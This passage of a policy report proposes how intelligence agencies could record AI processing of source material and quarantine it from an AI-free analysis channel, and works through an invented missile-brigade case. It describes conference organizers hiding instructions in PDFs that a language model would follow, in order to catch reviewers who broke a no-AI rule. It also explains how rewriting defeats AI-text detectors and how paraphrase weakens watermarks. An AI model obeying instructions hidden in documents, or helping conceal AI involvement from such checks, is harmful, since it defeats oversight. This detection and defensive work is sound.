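If AI processing is recorded with a yes-or-no mark, the whole report gets a "yes". So does any later report that cites it, even if the later author uses only the attaché's count, which no model has processed.

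If a report inherits an AI-processing mark from any source that has one, nearly every report will soon be marked. Suppose that 20 percent of source documents are marked and that each report draws on ten documents at random. The chance that a report has no marked source is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. If another report then draws on five of these reports, and they have no sources in common, it rests on 50 documents and its chance of staying unmarked is 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000. Even if only 5 percent of the original documents were marked, 92 percent of the second set of reports would inherit a mark, and readers would learn to ignore it.

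### What a useful record contains

The table is more useful to a leader than a single mark. Her most important judgment, that the brigade will move to its launch sites, depends partly on one machine-translated email. A linguist could check the translation against the original in a few minutes. If it is accurate, the agency can remove the translation mark from the judgment, but the drafting mark remains until someone examines the evidence behind the colleague's report.

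A check should remove only the mark for the step it tested. The linguist who translated the intercepted call from the recording can vouch for its English wording, but the mark for selection remains until someone samples the discarded calls.

Taint tracking has the same difficulty. A program may use marked data only to choose between two actions, so the result depends on the marked data but contains none of it. Simple trackers miss this influence, and trackers designed to catch all of it tend to mark far too much. Triage influences analysis in the same way, so the record for a selected item should describe the whole selection, including the model's version, the cutoff score, and how many items the model forwarded and discarded.

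Records this detailed already exist in other disciplines. *Best Current Practice*, published by GCVE, a project for cataloging security flaws in software, sets out a format for marking AI's part in a whole record or a single field. The format has four levels of AI involvement (none, assisted, augmented and generated), three levels of review (none, partial and full), and places for the model's name, version and provider.

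An intelligence agency would need to add the processing step and the judgment that depends on it. For the email, the entry might read "translation, model 212, version 3, no human review, supports the judgment on launch sites". The entry should also include the location of the original text, since no one can check the translation without it.

GCVE's "none" value is worth copying because it distinguishes an item that no AI processed from one whose field was left blank. If analysts treat a blank field as a "no", the least careful offices will seem to produce the reports with the least AI processing.

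Too much detail can also hide what matters. ICD 206 warns against exhaustive lists of sources and strongly encourages a short summary of the sources' strengths and weaknesses, including which ones genuinely corroborate each other. That summary would be a good place to note that the same model translated both intercepts behind a judgment. The full record of AI processing could stay in a database. If analysts marked what AI contributed, as Pfaff proposes, they would supply the record's entries for drafting, but the rest would have to come from linguists, collectors and the tools themselves.

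### When reading lowers the trust in an analyst's own work

Taint tracking, applied to reports, traces a document's sources. It misses a digest that gave an analyst an idea but does not appear in her argument. Another rule from computer security tracks the reader instead.

In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba, a computer scientist at the MITRE Corporation, developed rules to protect the trustworthiness of data, as earlier work had done for its secrecy. Under his low-water-mark rule, every program and every file has a level of trust. When a program reads a file, its new level is

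min(the program's level, the file's level).

The program then can't change anything with a higher level than its own. One untrustworthy file is therefore enough to lower the trust in all of the program's later work.

An AI-free channel could use three levels. Level 3 is for items that no model has processed, level 2 is for processed items that a qualified person has checked against the original, and level 1 is for everything else. An analyst starts the day at level 3 and drops to the lowest level of anything she reads. She stays at 3 after reading the attaché's cable, drops to 2 after a checked translation, and drops to 1 after the press digest. If she then listens to an original recording, she remains at 1, because the recording doesn't remove the influence of what she has already read.

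A judgment keeps its higher level only if she wrote and dated it before opening the digest. An AI-free channel could therefore have its analysts record a first view from level 3 items alone, then read the rest and write a second one. Leaders would see both, and any difference would show how much the processed items had changed the analysts' minds.

The rule would soon be useless if applied strictly. Levels never rise, so every analyst would probably be at level 1 within a week. A program can be restarted, but an analyst can't forget what she has read, and in Vicente and Matute's experiments people kept making a model's errors after it was removed. She also can't simply avoid processed material, because under American analytic standards she is supposed to use all available sources.

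The rule is also too strict when the processed item is irrelevant. A machine-translated article about fishing quotas shouldn't lower trust in an analyst's views on a missile brigade. An agency could soften the rule by giving her a separate trust level for each question. Someone would then have to decide which items bear on which question, and that is hard for an analyst to judge about her own thinking.

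### Where the marks disappear

Even a good record can get lost as people pass information along, probably most often because they paraphrase it. In the earlier brigade case, the shipping office repeated a colleague's judgment as if it were an established fact. ICD 206 would call for an endnote, because the office's advice to ferry operators depends on that judgment. But the endnote would cite the colleague's report, and readers would have to open that report to find any mark on the model's draft.

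A spoken briefing has no endnotes, and an official who briefs the president on the brigade is unlikely to explain who translated the email. If an analyst uses a briefing or a phone call as a source, her agency has to keep a record of it for at least a year. That record helps people who later investigate a mistake, but it doesn't help the person listening at the time.

Agencies also remove marks deliberately. They may cut sourcing from copies for readers with lower clearances, and they remove it from anything they publish. Some reports end with a tearline version, a less sensitive text for wider distribution, but the endnotes belong above the tearline. An AI-free analyst with full clearances should still be able to see everything, but one working from the tearline version may not.

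The directive offers a partial solution because a sanitized copy can keep a source's unclassified identifier, if there is one, when the rest of the endnote must be removed. If an agency filed the provenance record under the same identifier, a reader with the right clearance could look up the record, and the copy would reveal nothing about the model.

Allied reports are harder to trace. An endnote citing one names its country of origin, and ICD 505's notice rule covers only AI that American agencies develop, acquire or use. ICD 505 also directs officials to make American AI work with foreign partners' systems and to help share it where appropriate. A partner might therefore translate an intercept with the same model NSA uses, and a shared mistake would look like confirmation from a second country. To prevent this, the United States would need agreements with its partners to exchange processing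 records along with reports.

### Whether detectors can restore lost marks

If a report arrives without marks, an agency could run it through a detector of AI-written text, but even an accurate detector is a much weaker remedy than a record.

A detector examines only wording, so it can't reveal triage by a model. If a model selected an intercept and a person translated it, a person wrote every word of the text. A model's idea can also go undetected in the colleague's report, because an author who rewrites a model's draft can remove the patterns a detector looks for and keep the idea. A key judgment may be a single sentence, which gives a detector little text to analyze. When a detector flags a passage, it can't identify which model was responsible or which judgments depend on the passage.

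Detectors would also miss many AI-drafted reports. Suppose that authors used AI to draft half of 1,000 unmarked reports, and that a detector again catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. These rates are invented, and a real detector might do better on long, unedited text and worse on short or heavily edited reports. At these rates, the detector passes 475 human-drafted reports and 50 AI-drafted ones, so AI drafted nearly 10 percent of the reports that pass. An analyst who reads ten of them has about a 63 percent chance of reading at least one that AI drafted.

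A hidden watermark can work better. The developer slightly biases the model's choice of words, and software given the pattern can detect it later. Copying the text preserves the pattern, but paraphrasing and translation, both routine in intelligence work, can weaken or destroy it. Watermarking also requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which a foreign newspaper or an adversary has no reason to give.

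A processing tool can record its role when it translates, selects or drafts something, as the software behind NGA's label does. Nobody can reliably reconstruct that information later from the text. An unmarked report may or may not contain AI-processed material, so an AI-free channel should treat its status as unknown until someone has traced its sources.

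## What an input quarantine would require

Once an agency records what models did to each item, it can decide which items an AI-free channel may use. An input quarantine consists of the rules and staffing that keep AI-processed material out of the channel or admit it only under stated conditions. Keeping all of it out would leave analysts with very little to read, so the agency has to choose how much to exclude and how carefully to check the rest.

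### Four levels of quarantine

No agency appears to have published rules for an input quarantine. The four levels in the table are this report's own synthesis, based on the ways AI-processed inputs reach an analyst who doesn't use AI.

| Level | What the channel may read | What the agency needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Desk ban | Everything | Computers without AI tools and a way to check compliance | All four routes |
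| 2. Labeled inputs | Everything that has a provenance record | Complete records, and analysts who know how each kind of model fails | All four routes, though analysts can see where to be careful |
| 3. Reprocessing | Everything, but key judgments may rest only on items that people have reprocessed or that no model has touched | Linguists, original recordings and texts, the discard pile and several hours | Most of triage, and ideas from background reading |
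| 4. Separate line | Only what people have translated, sorted and written up from raw collection | The channel's own linguists, sorters and reports officers | AI that the sources themselves used, and human error |

A desk ban is the easiest level to implement, and it protects analysts' own reasoning. Labeling adds information but doesn't change the material analysts read. If an analyst can see that a model translated an email, she can ask a linguist to check it. But labeling can't restore an intercept that triage discarded. General warnings about AI errors also only partly protected people in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

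Reprocessing focuses limited human effort on the few items that matter most. It builds on the linguist's check that Martindale and Carpuat describe, but it would also cover triage, press summaries and colleagues' drafts, and the linguist would not see the machine's version.

A separate line gives the most independence and costs the most. At 30 seconds per item, 20 sorters on eight-hour shifts can read 19,200 items a day, about 2 percent of a million. They would have to pick a few sources in advance, such as the phones of one missile brigade, and monitor them in full. They would miss a phone that the brigade's deputy commander bought last week. An agency can't assemble such a line during a crisis, because linguists need years to learn a difficult dialect, so it would have to maintain the line in quiet times for a small number of questions.

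### Whether people obey a rule against AI

Every level depends on people keeping their agreement not to use AI. This applies to linguists as well as analysts, since a linguist who secretly starts from a machine translation defeats the purpose of reprocessing.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), an early study, examined 46 summaries of medical abstracts written by crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. It estimated that the workers had used language models for 33 to 46 percent of the summaries. The instructions didn't forbid this.

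A second 2023 study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues), tested ways to reduce workers' use of AI. An estimated 27.6 percent of workers who got no instructions about AI used a model. Asking workers not to use one lowered the figure to 24.0 percent, and combining the request with an obstacle, such as disabling copy and paste, lowered it to about 16 percent. Of the 31 workers who showed near-certain signs of AI use, such as impossibly fast work or text pasted from ChatGPT's website, only 11 admitted using a model.

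These figures are out of date because the tools and people's habits have changed. The general pattern is still useful to an agency. Obstacles reduced AI use more than requests did, and many people who broke the rule didn't say so. The researchers warned that obstacles can also make the remaining use harder to detect.

More recent evidence comes from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where researchers review one another's papers. ICML had two policies for reviewers. Policy A prohibited language models at every stage. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. The organizers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either, according to their own account, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

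To detect violations, the organizers hid instructions in each paper's PDF that a language model would read but a person would not see. A model that followed the instructions would include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A person then checked every review that contained the phrases. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

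They found that 506 reviewers who had agreed to use no AI had broken that agreement in 795 reviews. They deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers connected to 398 of the reviewers. They also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the phrases appeared in more than half of each person's reviews.

The 795 reviews were about 1 percent of all reviews, but the violation rate under Policy A must have been higher, because the total number of reviews includes those under Policy B. The method mainly catches people who give a model the PDF and copy its answer. The method was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so a careful reviewer could easily have avoided it.

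Intelligence analysts are employees with security clearances who typically work in secure rooms on computers that the agency controls. The agency can remove AI tools from those computers and log what people open, so it should get better compliance than a conference or a crowd-work site. But if it builds AI assistants into its ordinary analytic platforms, as the CIA plans to, it would need separate software for the AI-free channel.

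The agency would also have to define what counts as AI use. ICML's Policy A exempted "inadvertent use in tools that are not traditionally LLM-based", such as web search and spelling checkers. A similar exemption would make a desk ban easier to follow, but it would allow AI triage at the analyst's desk if a search tool ranks results with a model. The channel could use plain keyword search instead. The agency could also let analysts report accidental AI use without penalty, so that it can at least note the breach in the provenance record.

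### Deciding what analysts read first

Analysts who obey the rule still have to read some processed material, and the order in which they read it can affect their conclusions. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students estimated the chance of a military attack after receiving reports in different orders. A confirming report from an expert raised their estimates when it came first.

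Forensic scientists have a method for controlling this order, called linear sequential unmasking. One error shows the problem it addresses. FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and they were wrong. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, identify four ways in which bias could have entered:

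- A computer search had suggested Mayfield's print as a candidate.
- The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first studying each alone.
- They knew that he was on an FBI watch list.
- The colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had concluded.

An AI-free channel faces similar risks when a model selects its intercepts, when a linguist sees the machine's translation beside the original, and when an analyst reads a colleague's conclusion before forming her own. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI later put more emphasis on working in a fixed order, partly because of the official review of the Mayfield error.

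*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method. An examiner first studies only the trace from the crime scene, and records her findings and her confidence in them before she sees the suspect's sample. If her initial findings were tentative, she can reasonably revise them. If she was confident, a change needs extra scrutiny, such as a review by another examiner who doesn't know the earlier results. A laboratory could also prohibit changes to confident findings.

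This version suits work that compares patterns, such as fingerprints or handwriting. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended it to other kinds of expert decision. The expanded method ranks information by three properties: biasing power (how strongly an item pushes the reader toward one conclusion), objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who reads it) and relevance (how essential it is to the task). The examiner starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant items. Ideally a case manager does the ranking, so that the examiner doesn't have to read an item to decide whether she should see it.

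Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate the biasing power of different items from 1 to 5. A crime-scene sample gets a 1, and another examiner's decision about the same material gets a 4. By the same reasoning, an AI-free analyst should start with original recordings and documents and leave her colleagues' key judgments until last.

Experts may disagree about the rest of the order. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's testimony. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording and end with the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some worried that the child's visible emotions would bias them. The case for starting with the recording is stronger for an intercepted call, because a speaker's tone may be the only sign that a threat is conditional.

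### Tests of the method and objections from laboratories

The evidence for controlling the order in which people see information is mixed. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience assessing criminals. Participants used a standard scale to score an invented offender's risk of committing another crime, then decided how closely their own assessment should follow the score. One group never saw irrelevant details about the case, a second saw them before scoring, and a third saw them between scoring and making the final assessment.

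The irrelevant details biased people's assessments, and showing those details later didn't help. The results were about six times as likely if the delay had no effect as if it reduced the bias. The experiment tested only the order of information, without the other safeguards in the expanded method, and its participants weren't professionals. Still, it suggests that withholding an item until analysts have submitted a judgment is likely to help more than merely showing it to them later.

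Quigley-McBride and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories have had to work out for themselves how to apply the method, and they offer a worksheet to help. Some examiners see no need for such measures. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, an international survey, most forensic examiners thought they were immune to bias or could overcome it by willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing.

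Another objection is that context makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls this a persistent argument and cites a reply by William Thompson, who modeled how convictions change with the amount of evidence an examiner requires before declaring a match. If irrelevant information leads the examiner to require less evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly.

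Thompson's reply is weaker for intelligence, because much of the context is relevant. An analyst can hardly judge a brigade's plans without knowing its history, whereas a fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know about a suspect's past. An AI-free channel should therefore use the method mainly to delay relevant information, and withhold only irrelevant information.

### A procedure for reprocessing

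The procedure below is also an original synthesis, which borrows the case manager role and the order of reading from forensic science. The case manager reads everything, including the AI-assisted channel's draft, but does not write any of the AI-free assessment. The linguists see only what the case manager sends them. The AI-free analysts start work without seeing the AI-assisted draft.

1. The case manager lists the draft's key judgments and turns each into a neutral question. "The brigade is preparing to deploy" becomes "What will the brigade do in the next week?"
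2. She uses the provenance records to trace each judgment to its sources, and follows any cited report back to the items behind it.
3. She identifies the decisive items by asking whether a judgment would change if an item were wrong. If one model processed several items, she tests them together.
4. Linguists retranslate the decisive items from the original recording or text without seeing the machine's version. When a phrase is ambiguous, they write down both meanings.
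5. Someone who knows the language reads the original articles in place of any AI summary, including articles that the summary didn't cite.
6. Other linguists read a random sample of the discard pile, drawn mostly from the people and places in question.
7. The analysts read the reprocessed items and those that no model has touched. They write and date a first judgment, with a probability.
8. They then read the remaining processed material, ending with colleagues' reports, and write a second judgment. Leaders receive both, with the reasons for any change.

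If the analysts want to change a judgment they were confident about, another analyst who has read only the material from step 7 should review it. Hiding the machine's translation from the linguist matters for a similar reason. A machine's answer can sway what people perceive, as Stewart and Kukucka found with faces.

The case manager starts by choosing items that the AI-assisted channel's argument depends on, so her selection may carry over some of that channel's framing. The neutral questions and the discard sample reduce this problem, and the analysts should be free to ask for any other item.

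### Ten sources on one brigade

In an invented crisis, the AI-assisted channel's draft has ten sources and contains three key judgments: the missile brigade will likely move to its launch sites within a week, the navy has taken three ferries to carry it, and the move is a response to an allied naval exercise.

| Source | What models did | Judgment it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Call from the brigade to a fuel depot | Selected, transcribed, translated | Move |
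| Call from the depot to a truck driver | Selected, transcribed, translated | Move |
| Satellite image of trucks at the barracks | Selected | Move |
| Military attaché's count of the same trucks | Nothing | Move |
| Allied service's report of a coming operation | Unknown | Move |
| Informant's report that the barracks failed an inspection | Nothing | None |
| Digest of forty press articles | Summarized | Ferries |
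| Shipping office's report, which cites the digest | Unknown | Ferries |
| Colleague's report on the brigade's past exercises | Drafted | Motive |
| Foreign ministry statement on the allied exercise | Translated | Motive |

The AI-assisted analysts started with a 20 percent chance that the brigade would move to its launch sites, or odds of 1 to 4. They thought the first call tripled the odds, the second doubled them and the trucks doubled them again. That made the odds 12 to 4, or 75 percent. They gave the allied report no extra weight, because it might be based on the same calls. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, reserves the word "likely" for probabilities of 55 to 80 percent, so their wording was correct.

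The case manager removes one item at a time. Without the second call, the odds are 6 to 4, or 60 percent, which is still "likely". But one model translated both calls and could have made related errors in them, so she also removes them together. The odds are then 2 to 4, or 33 percent, which is "unlikely" under ICD 203. Because removing both calls changes the judgment, she sends both recordings to linguists.

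The first linguist hears a word that can mean either an exercise or an operation and writes down both meanings. In the second call, the machine translated what the driver will collect as "racks", which the AI-assisted analysts took to mean missile racks, but the second linguist hears a word for bunk beds. Meanwhile, five linguists read 300 of the 4,000 discarded calls from the brigade's town and find three about renting a school dormitory, which suggests that there are about 40 such calls among the 4,000.

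The AI-free analysts also start from odds of 1 to 4. They decide that the first call raises the odds by half, and that the trucks do too, since they fit a move out of condemned barracks as well as a deployment. The bunk beds and the dormitory together divide the odds by four. The result is about 0.56 to 4, or 12 percent, so their first judgment is "very unlikely".

The other two judgments also lose support. A linguist who reads the forty articles finds that the ferry story comes from one dockworker and that the ferry company's manager denies it. The shipping office's report adds nothing because it relies on the digest. A linguist retranslates the foreign ministry's statement and finds that it condemns the exercise but doesn't mention the brigade. The case manager asks the allied service which recordings and models it used, and the analysts leave its report out of their first judgment.

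Finally, the analysts read their colleague's report and learn that the brigade has deployed at short notice twice before. They decide that this doubles the odds, giving 22 percent, or "unlikely". The leader sees 12 and 22 percent from the AI-free channel and 75 percent from the AI-assisted one.

The AI-free analysts could still be wrong, since a brigade can leave condemned barracks and go straight to its launch sites. But the leader now knows that the disagreement depends largely on two recordings, and she can ask more linguists to listen to them.

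In this example, the linguists need about 14 hours of work: an hour for each call, two hours for the articles and ten hours for the discarded calls at two minutes each. Eight linguists could finish in about two hours. Tracing the sources beforehand and writing the first judgment afterward take an hour each, so the whole procedure takes four hours. If only two linguists know the dialect, it takes about nine. An agency with less time should have its linguists retranslate the decisive calls first and check a smaller sample of the discarded ones.

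### Objections to a quarantine

A quarantine can conflict with ICD 203, which requires that analysis be "informed by all relevant information available". Reprocessing meets this requirement by the end, because the analysts read everything before their second judgment. Analysts on a separate line never see most of what the agency has collected, so their work doesn't meet it.

The directive leaves some room for a separate line of analysis. Agencies apply its standards to suit each product's purpose and may add standards for particular missions. It also requires analysts to watch for influence from existing judgments, which a quarantine is meant to reduce, and requires that leaders hear about significant differences between two analytic units. An agency could therefore present the separate line's work as a check on an all-source assessment and list what the line's analysts didn't see. The agency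 should settle this arrangement in writing before a crisis, so that no analyst has to decide for herself whether she may ignore evidence.

Some collected material exists only in processed form. Software has to turn a radar satellite's echoes into an image before anyone can look at it, and an agency may have deleted a recording after a model transcribed it. A strict ban on processing would exclude both the image and the transcript.

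The agency can distinguish between software that follows a fixed formula to build an image and a model that guesses a missing word. The software is less likely to invent content, although its errors can also reach both channels. Where only a model's output survives, the AI-free channel can admit it with a label, but no key judgment should rest on it alone. The agency can also keep the originals of anything that might matter in a crisis. It can't recover originals it has already deleted, so this objection still holds for part of the archive.

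Critics can also argue that a separate line will make more mistakes because it has less evidence, and they are probably right. In the earlier model, separate inputs reduce joint failures only if shared errors are common enough to justify the lost evidence. Careful human work can also leave things out. In the crowd-work experiment, people told directly not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, even among summaries that the researchers' detector classified as human.

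Reprocessing largely avoids this problem because it removes no evidence permanently. Its main drawback is that it takes linguists' time away from other countries and questions. A separate line is easiest to justify for a few questions on which a shared mistake could start a war.

The hardest objection to answer is that analysts can't undo the effect of what they have already read. Oberlader and Verschuere cite an analysis of 48 tests with 8,474 participants, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they were told to ignore it. An analyst who has spent a month reading AI-drafted reports on the brigade is still influenced by their framing, even if the case manager gives her only clean items today.

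Recording a dated first judgment protects it from what the analyst reads later, but it could still reflect what she read the month before. The agency could assign people who haven't recently worked on the question, though they would know less about the brigade. It could also keep a few specialists on the separate line permanently, so that their knowledge comes mostly from sources that people have processed. Neither option fully removes the influence of earlier reading, so leaders should know what the analysts read before the crisis.

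Recording a first judgment may lead analysts to cling to it after better evidence arrives. In another experiment that Otgaar and colleagues describe, students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict, which influenced their final one. To check for this effect, a second analyst who hasn't seen the first analyst's judgment could read all the evidence and write her own. A large gap between their final judgments would suggest that the first analyst had held on too long.

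### Planting errors to see who catches them

An agency could test these arguments by planting known errors in the inputs for an exercise and counting how many each channel catches. This test is an original proposal, though parts of it have precedents. Martindale and Carpuat deliberately included misleading translations in their study of analysts. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, planned a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work without AI or with one of two kinds of AI help.

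The agency would start with a past crisis whose outcome it knows but the participants don't. Linguists and senior analysts would check the inputs, then plant errors from all four routes:

- a translation that turns "exercise" into "operation"
- a relevant call moved to the discard pile
- a press digest that omits a denial
- a colleague's report that leaves out a plausible explanation

Real mistakes by the agency's own models would be better than invented ones, because they would look like the errors analysts face. The planted items should stay on a separate network so a false intercept can't end up in a real report.

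Analysts who had never seen the material would be randomly assigned to one of three teams: an AI-assisted team, an AI-free team that only bans AI at analysts' desks, and an AI-free team that uses reprocessing. All three would receive the same inputs. A team would be credited with catching an error if it identified the faulty item, found the missing one or raised the missing explanation. A correct answer alone wouldn't count, because a team can be right by luck.

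The most useful measure is the share of the AI-assisted team's misses that an AI-free team catches. Suppose the agency plants 50 errors and the AI-assisted team misses 40. If the team with a desk ban catches 8 of those 40 and the team with reprocessing catches 20, they catch 20 and 50 percent. About 40 missed errors for each arrangement would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is far fewer than the 700 questions needed to compare joint failure rates, because every planted error tests the channels directly. The agency would need more missed errors if a team tended to catch or miss all the errors in an exercise.

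Planted errors don't show how often real ones occur. To estimate that, linguists would have to retranslate a random sample of the items both channels had recently used, and reviewers would have to sample the discard pile. The agency needs to know both how often shared errors occur and what fraction of them the channel catches, because catching half of them is much more useful if they are common.

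Participants who expect planted errors will probably check more carefully than they do at work, so the exercise is likely to overstate how many they would normally catch. The agency could reduce this effect by including rounds without planted errors and not telling the teams which ones they are. It can also count the sound items a team disputes in those rounds to estimate how many false alarms that team would raise in a real crisis.
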